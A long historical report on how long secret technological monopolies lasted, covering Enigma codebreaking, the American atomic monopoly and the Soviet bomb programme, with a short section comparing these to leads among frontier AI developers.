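# How long secret technological monopolies have lasted, from the atomic bomb to codebreaking

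## What a secret monopoly is and how its length is measured

A secret technological monopoly is a period in which one state or agency has a powerful capability that no rival has, and relies on secrecy to preserve that advantage. Historians can now document several cases from the twentieth century. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. The United States built the atomic bomb and for four years was the only country with one. In the Venona project, American codebreakers read some of the messages between Moscow and its spies. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, mathematicians invented a form of encryption that American academics independently reinvented a few years later. The most recent case is stealth, the American aircraft designs that radar can barely detect.

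These episodes are relevant to AI today, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and nobody knows how long the leaders can stay ahead. RAND, an American research institute, describes two opposing expectations about very advanced AI: either rivals will invest and imitate until the early leader's advantage wears away, or the leader could make its advantage permanent. History cannot settle that dispute, but it can show how long some earlier monopolies lasted, provided that people measure the same thing each time.

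### Capability, existence and method

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb can reasonably be said to have lasted three weeks or four years, depending on whether it ended when the public learned of the bomb or when another country tested one. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, exploded a test device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima, and President Truman told the public what it was. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

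*Exclusive capability* is the period in which only one holder, together with any allies it chose to share with, has the capability. This is what most people mean by a monopoly. For the bomb, it lasted the four years between the first American test and the first Soviet one. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin dates the American monopoly by the same two tests.

*Secret existence* is the period in which rivals or the public do not know that anyone has developed the technology. For the public, the atomic bomb's secret existence lasted the three weeks between the New Mexico test and Hiroshima. The Soviet government had agents inside the project, so it did not depend on announcements to learn about the bomb.

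*Secret method* is the period in which others may know that a technology works but not how to make it work. For the bomb, this period has no clear end date. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. It gave general technical information but, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, no atomic secrets. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, the physicist who wrote the report, Henry DeWolf Smyth, later named two of the things he had left out. One was the design of the diffusion barriers at Oak Ridge, the porous screens that separated lighter, fissionable uranium atoms from heavier ones. The other was the unexpectedly strong absorption of neutrons by xenon, a by-product of fission, which nearly kept the plutonium reactors at Hanford from running. An engineer who knew from the newspapers that atomic bombs worked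 would still have had to discover or steal such details.

Revealing that a technology works can speed the loss of the secret of how to make it. In 1962, Smyth called Hiroshima "the great disclosure" because scientists everywhere already knew the basic principles, and once they also knew that a bomb could be made, any large industrial country with good engineers would make one in time. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, Quist's chapter in a manual on government classification, approvingly quotes a 1982 panel of the US National Academies on technology in general: "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence". A government that doubts whether a project can succeed will hesitate to spend a fortune on it, and proof that somebody else has succeeded removes the doubt. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) quotes a Lockheed engineer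 who worked on stealth as saying that keeping an adversary from learning that anyone has solved the problem is a purpose of secrecy in its own right.

A state can also demonstrate a weapon without necessarily revealing advances in how it works, as Bernard Brodie noted in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*.

### When the clock starts and stops

To make durations comparable, this report measures each monopoly from the first working demonstration of a capability to a rival's first demonstration of the same capability. By this measure, the atomic monopoly lasted four years and six weeks.

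A demonstration here means that the technology worked, regardless of who saw it. The Soviet government kept its first nuclear test secret, but American aircraft detected the radioactivity. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) told the public on 23 September, 25 days after the monopoly ended. In codebreaking and secret mathematics, the gap between event and announcement can run to decades, so dating by announcements would badly distort the measured lengths.

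A harder difficulty is what Gordin calls the problem of specification. Americans in the late 1940s argued about when the Soviet Union would have the bomb, but most were vague about what that meant. It could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device, holding a stockpile, or being able to hit American cities. The first test is an early endpoint for the monopoly, because a country can test a device before it has an arsenal. Someone interested in the military balance would choose a later one, though the date of the first test is at least undisputed.

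Brow, a US Air Force officer who compared radar, atomic weapons and stealth to see how long technological advantages last, chose differently. Brow counts the stealth advantage from the mid-1980s to 2002, around the time when China and Russia began to field defences meant to keep American forces at a distance. Neither had flown a stealth fighter by then. Brow was measuring how long stealth stayed useful, and a rival can make a machine less useful without being able to build one. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the result is not comparable with the four years of the atomic monopoly.

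Some monopolies end without any rival catching up. The holder may publish, the war may end, or the target of a codebreaking effort may change its ciphers. In such cases it is best to state what ended the monopoly and treat its duration as a minimum, because nobody can know how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call such durations censored. Another example is the recovery time of a patient who is still ill when a study ends.

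A secret monopoly lasts until someone the holder meant to exclude acquires the capability, so sharing it with an ally does not end the monopoly. The Manhattan Project, for example, was a joint effort of the United States, Britain and Canada, with émigré scientists from across Europe, although the United States controlled the weapons by the time it used them. If a second country's knowledge were enough to end a monopoly, the atomic bomb would never have counted as one.

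Allies make a secret harder to keep. Quist argues in *Security Classification of Information* that the chance of a secret reaching an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. For careless talk between colleagues, the chance may rise with the square of that number, because there are more pairs of people who might talk. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, though few of them knew what it was for.

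### Ciphers, keys and cryptanalysis

Three of the cases are about secret writing. A cipher is a rule for scrambling messages, and a key is the changeable setting that sender and receiver use with it. One very old cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and that number is the key. With a key of 3, BOMB becomes ERPE, and with a key of 4 it becomes FSQF. The receiver, who knows the key, counts back the same number of places to recover the message.

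Because the rule is separate from the setting, or key, an army can issue the same machine to thousands of operators and change the key every day. An enemy who captures a machine still cannot read the next day's messages with it.

Cryptanalysis means reading enciphered messages without being given the key. The alphabet shift is easy to break because only 25 keys change the text, and a person can try them all. Better ciphers have far too many keys to try, so the cryptanalyst has to find a shortcut. Some letters are much more common than others in any language, and a weak cipher preserves this pattern. Operators also make mistakes, such as opening every message with the same greeting or using a key twice. A codebreaker who correctly guesses one word of the original can work backwards towards the setting that scrambled it.

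The physicist Louis Ridenour distinguished two kinds of secret before a Senate committee in 1946. If he refused to tell you a number he was thinking of, you would have no way to find it out, but if he refused to tell you the critical mass of uranium-235 (how much of it a bomb needs), you could discover it yourself. *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (Quist, 1993) generalizes this distinction. *Subjective* secrets, such as the date of an invasion, are arbitrary and changeable, and an enemy can get them only through theft or a leak. *Objective* secrets are facts of nature, or techniques for using them, that any competent rival may discover. A cipher key is arbitrary, like Ridenour's number, but an outsider can work it out when there is a flaw in the cipher or in the way people use it.

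It also makes a codebreaking monopoly fragile in a way that an atomic one is not. A bomb is more useful as a threat when rivals know about it. But a government that reads another's messages has to hide the fact, because the other side would change its system if it found out, and the capability would be lost.

### Frontier models and leads

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. OpenAI describes frontier systems as capable of "broad, complex cognitive labor", in contrast to narrow tools such as image recognition. Many companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights private; these are called closed models. An open-weight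 model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

A lead is the time between the first holder's reaching a capability and the next one's reaching it. For the bomb, one test on each side gives the answer. AI models improve by degrees, so analysts have to pick a score and ask when each side reached it. The developer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as

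gap = D − T

where D is the release date of the model that is behind and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index of difficult tests, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The gap was therefore 3.4 months. It does not follow that GLM-5.2's makers would draw level with the front-runner in another 3.4 months. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60, and the gap records only how long ago the leaders had passed the point that the follower had now reached.

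The measured length of a lead also depends on the score used. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. In October, its *Open-weight models* page put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Leads of this kind differ from the older monopolies in that the companies sell the models openly and keep the method secret. These calculations also depart slightly from the dating rule, because they measure the time from release to release, while a laboratory has a working model for some time before releasing it. The error cancels if leader and follower wait equally long, but the published figure understates the real lead if the leader waits longer.

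### Whether secrecy did the work

All the historical monopolies were guarded and classified, but people with experience of military secrecy have long disagreed about how much these measures helped to preserve them. The journalist Hanson Baldwin argued in 1946 that no military secret stays secret for long. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, said in 1948 that such talk "flies in the face of the facts", and cited American work on detecting submarines.

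The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, sided mostly with Baldwin. Its task force on secrecy guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year. It added that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. That claim is somewhat suspect, because in 1970 the public still did not know that Britain had read Enigma, and because any generalization from known secrets leaves out those that are still secret.

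Quist reasons that when security works as planned and the owner does not release the secret, the lead lasts as long as the adversary needs to make the discovery independently. That time depends largely on factors outside a security officer's control. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the biggest class of atomic secret was the skill of American workers and managers. Much of that skill was tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents do not fully convey, so it would have been hard to give away even on purpose.

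Smyth thought that neither the official report nor Soviet espionage had mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success. In his view, more secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, beyond the time they needed anyway for the enormous industrial effort. Smyth had an interest in that conclusion because he was defending the decision to publish. Brow, who had no such interest, also found that security lengthens an advantage only slightly. But the same study credits secrecy with guaranteeing the American advantage in stealth until 1991, and three cases are a small basis for ranking causes.

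The best evidence in each case is what the rival knew and when. If a rival never started because it did not know the technology was possible, secrecy caused the delay. If it knew, and perhaps even had stolen documents, but still took years, the delay came mostly from the factories, materials or skill required. It may also have known but not wanted the technology enough to pay for it. Need varies between countries. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* traces the American work on stealth in the 1970s partly to improvements in radar, which had given air defences a large advantage over aircraft.

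## Reading Enigma, 1932 to 1945

Enigma was a cipher machine that the German armed forces used for much of their secret radio traffic until 1945. Polish mathematicians began reading messages from its military version in December 1932. They gave their methods to Britain and France in 1939, and during the war a British organisation at Bletchley Park solved thousands of Enigma messages. Ultra was the British name for intelligence obtained by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers. Germany never established that its enemies were reading Enigma, but its routine changes to the machine and the keys several times stopped the codebreakers from reading messages until they found a new method.

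### How the machine worked

When an operator pressed a letter on the machine's keyboard, an electric current passed through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then lit one of 26 lamps to show the enciphered letter.

The plugboard was a panel with a socket for each letter. A cable between two sockets swapped those letters, so with A joined to X, the current from the A key continued as if the operator had pressed X. From 1941 the standard was ten cables, which swapped twenty letters and left six unchanged.

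A rotor was a disc with 26 electrical contacts on each face and irregular wiring between them, so a current entering at one letter came out at another. The right-hand rotor turned one place with each keystroke. Every 26 keystrokes it moved the middle rotor, which moved the left one at longer intervals. An operator who typed A three times might therefore get D, then Q, then M, which defeated the old method of counting common letters.

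The reflector sat beyond the left-hand rotor, and its 13 wires joined its 26 contacts in pairs. It sent the current back through the rotors by a different path and then through the plugboard to a lamp. The scrambling therefore worked in both directions, so if T gave Z at some setting, Z gave T. The receiver could set up an identical machine, type in the scrambled text and read the message from the lamps. But the current could never return along the path it had taken out, so no letter could encipher to itself.

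Both operators looked up the daily key in printed tables. It specified which rotors to insert and in what order, which letters to join on the plugboard, and how to set a movable ring on each rotor. For each message, the sender also chose three letters, called the message key, for the rotors' starting positions.

Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts the settings that Allied codebreakers typically faced. Army operators picked three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. Three rotors with 26 positions each gave 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. For the plugboard, there are 230,230 ways to choose which twenty letters to swap. The first of the twenty can have any of 19 partners, the next unpaired letter any of 17, and so on down to 1, which makes 654,729,075 possible pairings. Multiplying these two numbers gives 150,738,274,937,250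 plugboard arrangements, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The total is

60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

Miller's own total is about 10²³ because it also includes the ring settings. Even with the smaller number, trying every setting at a million a second would take about five million years.

Nearly all of that number comes from the plugboard. Without it there are only about a million combinations of rotor order and position, few enough for a machine to search. Gaj and Orłowski point out in *Facts and myths of Enigma* that the best methods never involved trying every key. The codebreakers recovered the key one part at a time, and usually found the rotors first.

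### The Polish break

In September 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau hired three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. Rejewski started from a weakness in German procedure. Operators enciphered the three-letter message key twice, in case of poor reception, and sent the six letters at the start of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same letter of the key, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

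Rejewski's *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* explains how to use this. If one message had D as its first letter and V as its fourth, another had V and P in those positions, and a third had P and F, they formed the chain D–V–P–F. Further messages extended the chain until it closed on itself. About sixty messages from one day supplied all the chains. Operators also liked lazy keys such as AAA, and Rejewski assumed this to work out how the machine had scrambled each of the six letters. That gave six equations with four unknowns: the plugboard, the wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, the right-hand rotor, and everything to the left of it.

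Nobody knows whether those equations can be solved as they stand. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher department, was selling documents to French intelligence, which passed the daily keys for September and October 1932 to Warsaw. The keys gave Rejewski the plugboard settings. The second unknown held up the work until he guessed that the Germans had connected the letters in alphabetical order. He then quickly worked out the rotor wiring.

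Rejewski later called the spy's material the decisive factor, but it was not enough by itself. French codebreakers had seen Schmidt's first documents in 1931 and declared Enigma unbreakable, and the British had filed their copies away. Rejewski credited the Polish chiefs with understanding that they needed mathematicians considerably earlier than other cipher bureaus did.

Only Poland could read the military Enigma for the next six and a half years, and German changes repeatedly forced it to revise its methods. The Poles spent more than a year preparing a card index of chain lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings then possible, which reduced the search for a daily key to 10 or 15 minutes. In November 1937, when the index was ready, the Germans changed the reflector and the Poles had to compile it again. Early in 1938 they were reading about 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted.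 That September a new procedure for message keys made the index useless for military traffic. Within about two months the Poles had built a search machine, the *bomba*, and begun making sets of perforated sheets that served the same purpose. In December the Germans issued two extra rotors, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the new wiring too, but they had far too little equipment to search all the orders and could now read military messages only about one time in ten.

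On 25 and 26 July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, the Poles explained their methods to British and French codebreakers at a meeting near Warsaw and arranged for each country to get a replica of the machine. Neither the British nor the French had worked out the rotor wiring. Dillwyn Knox, the chief British expert, first asked about the connections that Rejewski had guessed, and according to Knox's niece, the simple answer made him furious. The transfer probably saved the monopoly, because Poland no longer had the resources to keep up with German changes, and within weeks its Cipher Bureau had to burn its papers and flee.

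### Guessed phrases and the bombe

Bletchley Park began with Polish methods and broke into the German air force's Enigma in January 1940. On 10 May, the day Germany attacked France, the Germans stopped enciphering the message key twice, and every method that relied on the repetition failed. For a while the codebreakers depended on operators' bad habits, such as leaving the rotors in the position in which they had inserted them.

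The lasting solution was to attack the text of the message. Military messages contain much that an outsider can guess, such as full titles, greetings, weather forecasts and reports that there is nothing to report. The codebreakers called a guessed phrase a *crib*. Sometimes they had an exact one, because the Germans had sent the same message in another cipher that Bletchley could already read. Henry Spencer (1988), summarizing a book by the naval intelligence veteran Patrick Beesly in *More evidence for an old risk*, writes that German weather aircraft were so useful as a source of cribs that the Admiralty had to discourage the Royal Air Force from shooting them down, without giving the reason.

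The codebreaker first had to find where in the message the phrase stood. Here the reflector helped, because no letter could encipher to itself. Take an invented example, in which the intercepted text runs XERTPKWB and the codebreaker expects the word WETTER, German for "weather":

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted text | X | E | R | T | P | K | W | B |
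| Word starts at 1 | W | **E** | T | **T** | E | R | | |
| Word starts at 2 | | W | E | **T** | T | E | R | |
| Word starts at 3 | | | W | E | T | T | E | R |

The first two placements are impossible because Enigma would have had to encrypt the letters in bold as themselves, which it could not do. The third is possible. A wrong placement of a twenty-letter phrase has slightly more than a 50% chance of producing such a clash.

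The British *bombe*, which Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, then searched for rotor settings that could have produced the match. Suppose T became K at one point in the phrase. The machine tested a rotor setting by assuming a plugboard partner for T, say A. If the rotors and reflector turned A into M at that setting, K's partner had to be M. If K occurred elsewhere in the phrase, its partner determined the partner of a third letter, and so on. When the chain led back to T and required a partner other than A, the assumption was false. If every possible partner for T failed, the rotor setting was wrong.

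The bombe followed these implications electrically, all at once, and stopped at any setting it could not rule out, which people then checked by hand. It did not have to try the 150 million million plugboard arrangements. A run took about 15 minutes for one rotor order, so a single bombe could cover all 60 in 15 hours. The first went into service in 1940, and Britain built about 210 during the war. Because the method relied on what the Germans wrote, it kept working when they later changed how they sent their keys.

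### A monopoly that needed constant renewal

Bletchley Park grew from about 120 staff in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) by Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. The work needed so many people partly because the Germans at one point had about fifty Enigma keys in use, for different services and regions, and changed each one at midnight. Staff had usually worked out the most important keys by breakfast, and could then read the rest of that day's messages as they came in.

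The codebreakers' success was never complete. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* cites a Bletchley report on more than 100,000 non-naval messages from March 1944. The codebreakers had solved the keys for slightly more than half of them, including 62 per cent of the air force's messages but only 30 per cent of the army's.

The German navy's messages were even harder to read. Its operators followed stricter procedures and picked their three rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 336 orders. The codebreakers could not read naval messages regularly until the Royal Navy captured key lists and a machine from a weather ship and a submarine, U-110, in May 1941. From June they knew where many U-boats were waiting, and the Admiralty could send convoys round them. In an earlier lecture also called *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) says that U-boats sank 282,000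 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, and an average of 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. By one calculation, which allows for the growing number of U-boats, the decrypts saved about 350 ships.

In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor. This rotor did not turn during a message, but it could start in any of 26 positions, so a search took 26 times as long. One of the existing bombes would have needed about three months to try every setting for a single crib. Bletchley could not read the U-boat messages again until December.

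The effects of the gap are harder to measure than its length. Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing the ULTRA Secret* reports that one group of six U-boats found five of the six westbound convoys it was looking for in May and June 1942. In two months of the previous summer, when the codebreakers were reading the traffic, U-boats had attacked only one of about fifty North Atlantic convoys. But most of the U-boats spent the first half of 1942 off the American coast, where the United States had not yet organised convoys, and sinkings there would have been heavy in any case. The Admiralty's tracking room also kept plotting U-boats from radio bearings and sightings, which Spencer reports worked moderately well, to the surprise of many people. Losses on the convoy routes rose steeply when the U-boats returned to the mid-Atlantic in the autumn.

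Deutsch correctly suspected in 1977 that the recovery in December was due to another capture. In October British sailors had taken codebooks from a sinking submarine, U-559. Sinkings fell until the end of February 1943, then rose in March almost to a level that would have disrupted Britain's supplies, although the codebreakers were reading much of the traffic. By then there were too many U-boats to steer around. The Allies drove them out of the North Atlantic in May by attacking them with long-range aircraft, better radar and stronger escorts. Hinsley credits Ultra with making those forces far more effective.

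Britain could not build enough four-rotor bombes, so in 1942 the US Navy took on the job. About 120 American bombes went into operation before the war ended, and from September 1943 the Allies could find U-boat keys reliably and quickly. Without an ally, Britain might not have kept this ability.

### Hiding the source

Germany could have made Enigma safe with some effort, so the Allies disguised where their information came from. Only people on an approved list received Ultra. Many of the reports named an invented secret agent, "Boniface", as their source. Commanders could act on a decrypt only if they had a second source that would explain the action, such as a prisoner's statement or a radio bearing.

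In the Mediterranean, where decrypts revealed the sailings of Axis supply ships, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight each ship before it was attacked, then report the sighting by radio so that the enemy would overhear it. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had 25 submarines and three reconnaissance aeroplanes.

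This trick did not work in the Atlantic, where the British were trying to avoid the U-boats and the Germans might wonder why more submarines were finding fewer convoys. The British therefore spread stories about miraculous radar, told their airmen to repeat them under interrogation, and let captured U-boat men write home about the radar.

### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

The Germans noticed possible leaks and investigated them several times, but always concluded that Enigma was sound. They relied partly on its number of settings, confusing the number of keys with the work needed to find one. A German cryptographer quoted by Miller conceded that no cipher was absolutely unsolvable in theory, but wrote that Enigma, with correct handling of the keys, "must be regarded as virtually incapable of solution".

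The investigators also expected the enemy to capture machines and key lists from time to time. They thought a capture would expose one network until the next change of keys. Since captures did happen, they could blame any leak on one. Otherwise they suspected spies, careless talk or radar. After the British found and sank the battleship *Bismarck*, the investigators blamed loose talk and secret agents.

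These assumptions shaped the German response to a warning in August 1943. German intelligence heard from a source in the US Navy Department that the Allies had been reading orders to U-boats for months. According to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014), a post on an intelligence history blog, the German navy's security staff ruled out continuous reading but accepted that a sunken U-boat might have given up its key list. They ordered an emergency change, in which operators altered the day's key with a secret word. This was a sensible defence against someone holding a stolen list, but did little against an enemy who worked out each day's key from the messages.

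Ratcliff blames the failure more on organisation than on the machine or Nazism. Separate agencies served the army, navy and air force, and they cooperated badly. Their staff would not admit mistakes or ask others to help investigate. Spencer notes that the signals staff ran the inquiries themselves and always found that they were not at fault.

According to the blog post, German army codebreakers worried throughout the war that someone might solve Enigma, and interrogated Polish staff about the pre-war break. In late 1944 a naval analyst, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed that the four-rotor machine could be solved with a crib of 25 letters. So the Germans had people capable of finding the weakness, but for most of the war no one with both that skill and enough independence had the job of looking for it in the navy. The evidence of a break was also less clear than it seems in hindsight, because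 decrypts often arrived days late or incomplete, and the Allies' mistakes suggested they were using a less reliable source.

### What German codebreakers read

The Royal Navy made a similar mistake. German codebreakers had been reading British naval ciphers since before the war, and between 1940 and 1943 their decrypts revealed the positions of up to 60 per cent of Allied North Atlantic convoys, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book. From January to June 1942 the Germans also read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which kept General Rommel well informed about British forces in the desert. Delays limited the value of such successes. In the first twenty days of March 1943 the Germans decrypted 175 messages about convoys, but only ten in time to use them.

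Deutsch writes that for years the British navy ignored signs that the Germans were reading its convoy cipher. Early in 1943 Rodger Winn, who was in charge of tracking U-boats, became convinced that they were and pressed for action. The proof came from a decrypted Enigma message to U-boat captains, which revealed that U-boat command was getting its information from British signals. The Admiralty then replaced the cipher. The British were at first almost as complacent as the Germans, but they could discover their own leak because they were reading the enemy's messages. German codebreakers could not discover theirs the same way, because the British sent Ultra to commanders using one-time pads, which are unbreakable when used correctly.

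### What reached Moscow

Britain kept the source from its Soviet ally as well. A week after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain began sending Moscow summaries of the intelligence, which it said came from senior German officers through Switzerland. The British were cautious partly because Enigma messages showed that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so the contents of a decrypt sent to Moscow might get back to Berlin.

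John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park, bypassed this arrangement. For a short period before and after the battle of Kursk in the summer of 1943, he gave decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London. Hinsley, who does not name him, says the British had already sent Moscow the central facts about the German attack. The decrypts would have added detail, and Soviet intelligence also learned from them where the official summaries came from.

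A government that Britain meant to exclude had therefore learned of the secret about two years before the end of the war. This did not give it the ability to break Enigma, because solved messages do not show how to solve the next day's. The historian David Kahn claimed in 1967 that Soviet codebreakers had solved some Enigma messages by 1942. If so, the monopoly was less exclusive than the British believed, though Hinsley thought that the Soviets had little signals intelligence of their own.

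### How far Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley's best-known estimate is that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He argues that without decrypts about Rommel's supply ships, the Allies would have lost Egypt in 1942 and needed at least another year to clear North Africa. Without Ultra to help them reroute convoys, they would also have lost much more shipping. These setbacks would have prevented them from invading Normandy in 1944, and a later landing would have met stronger defences, so Hinsley puts the invasion in 1946 at the earliest.

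Other estimates are lower. A British Academy memoir of Hinsley reports him as saying that without Ultra the war would have lasted certainly one year longer and perhaps two. Kahn also put the saving at two years. He had earlier called intelligence a secondary factor and argued that the Allies would have won even with the worst intelligence, because they had more men and more industry. That view is compatible with his estimate, which concerns how long the war lasted rather than who won it. Hinsley also rejected the idea that Ultra won the war.

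The main objection to such estimates is that they remove Ultra and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Without Ultra, the Allies would have noticed that they were losing ships and changed their plans, perhaps by moving escorts and landing craft from the Pacific. The Soviet army might have reached Berlin anyway. The United States also had the atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. When an audience member raised this, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have dropped it on a Germany that was still fighting, but he thought the question too speculative to include. That is a large omission from an estimate in which the war in Europe continues until 1947 or 1949. A saving of a year or so seems easier to defend than one of four years, though neither can be tested.

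### The end of the monopoly

Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended the monopoly, because there were no more German military messages to read. It had lasted, with gaps, almost twelve and a half years from Rejewski's break. During that time it passed from Poland to Britain and then to an Anglo-American partnership. The figure is a minimum, since Germany had not discovered the secret and the public did not learn of it until 1974. German forces were introducing a new cipher machine when the war ended, but the mathematician Cipher Deavours, in a comment printed with Rejewski's article, judged that the Allies would have found it even easier to break than Enigma.

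## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949, and how the Soviet Union ended it

Unlike the Germans, who did not know that Enigma had been broken, Soviet leaders knew about the American atomic project years before it produced a bomb. Even so, the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the New Mexico test until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the same device in Kazakhstan.

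### What a follower needed

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the work of building an atomic bomb into parts and grades each by difficulty. The basic physics was public by spring 1939: a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and the split releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A country also needed uranium, a government willing to spend heavily on something that might not work, and one of two nuclear explosives, with a bomb design suited to it.

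The first explosive is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, uranium-238, so a factory has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, a process called enrichment. The American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending.

The second is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by turning some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. The uranium sits in lumps inside graphite or heavy water, which slow the neutrons, making them more likely to split further nuclei. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium. The plutonium works at Hanford took about 20 per cent of the budget.

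Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Ord warns against judging difficulty by cost, because very few scientists could do the work and no country could quickly get more.

### Why the implosion design was worth stealing

A chain reaction sustains itself only in a large enough amount of fissile material, called the critical mass. A bomb has to keep its material below that threshold until it is fired, then push it well past that point before the heat of the reaction blows it apart.

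In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another. Each piece is too small to explode alone, but together they exceed the critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes the design as reliable but terribly inefficient, and the bomb needed 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

Scientists at Los Alamos had hoped to build a gun-type plutonium bomb as well. In 1944 they found that plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-240, an isotope whose nuclei often split spontaneously. The neutrons this released would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would fizzle. No practical gun could join the pieces fast enough to prevent this.

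The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides within microseconds. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so at twice the density a quarter of the material is enough. The squeeze has to be even, but an explosion spreads outwards from the point where it starts, and several such waves would distort the ball. Los Alamos therefore developed explosive lenses, which were charges shaped to bend the waves inwards into a single shrinking sphere. All the charges had to fire at almost the same instant, and a small initiator at the centre had to supply neutrons at the right moment.

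Nobody had built an implosion bomb before. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) lists the unknowns, including how to combine many diverging explosions into a single converging one and how to prepare with hardly any plutonium to test. The laboratory reorganised itself around the problem and ran hundreds of experiments, but most of its scientists still would not trust the bomb in combat without a full-scale test. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), all modern nuclear weapons derive from this design.

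The design of the implosion bomb was much easier to pass on than to develop. A physicist could describe the bomb's arrangement, dimensions and materials in a few pages. From those pages, a rival would also learn that the plutonium gun was a dead end and that implosion worked. The rival would still have to build plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford.

### Soviet physics before Hiroshima

The Soviet Union had physicists who could use this information. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a strong physics community that formed there in the 1920s and 1930s (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. In 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. This estimate was too low, but like British estimates of the time,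 it made a bomb look feasible. The German invasion that June stopped nearly all the work.

American secrecy helped restart Soviet nuclear research. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics and concluded that there must be a secret project. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge him to start a Soviet project. Stalin approved a small research project in September, and Igor Kurchatov became its scientific head.

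Kurchatov's colleagues had made one serious mistake: they had considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed uniformly with graphite or heavy water. They had calculated correctly that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 Soviet intelligence reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. After learning this, the Soviet physicists almost immediately thought of arranging the uranium in separate lumps. They also learned from the reports that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb. They could now pursue the cheaper of the two routes to a bomb, but for two more years Kurchatov had too little uranium and too few people to make much progress.

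### Hiroshima as proof

The Soviet government had known since the autumn of 1941 that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, who later took Enigma decrypts from Bletchley Park, had passed on the findings of the MAUD committee, which had studied the question for the British government. The Soviets did not act on the findings for a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the material was a trap.

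That suspicion lasted. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project on the eve of the New Mexico test but still felt no urgency, which a KGB officer attributed to Beria's doubts about his own intelligence reports. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, when the American project employed more than 100,000.

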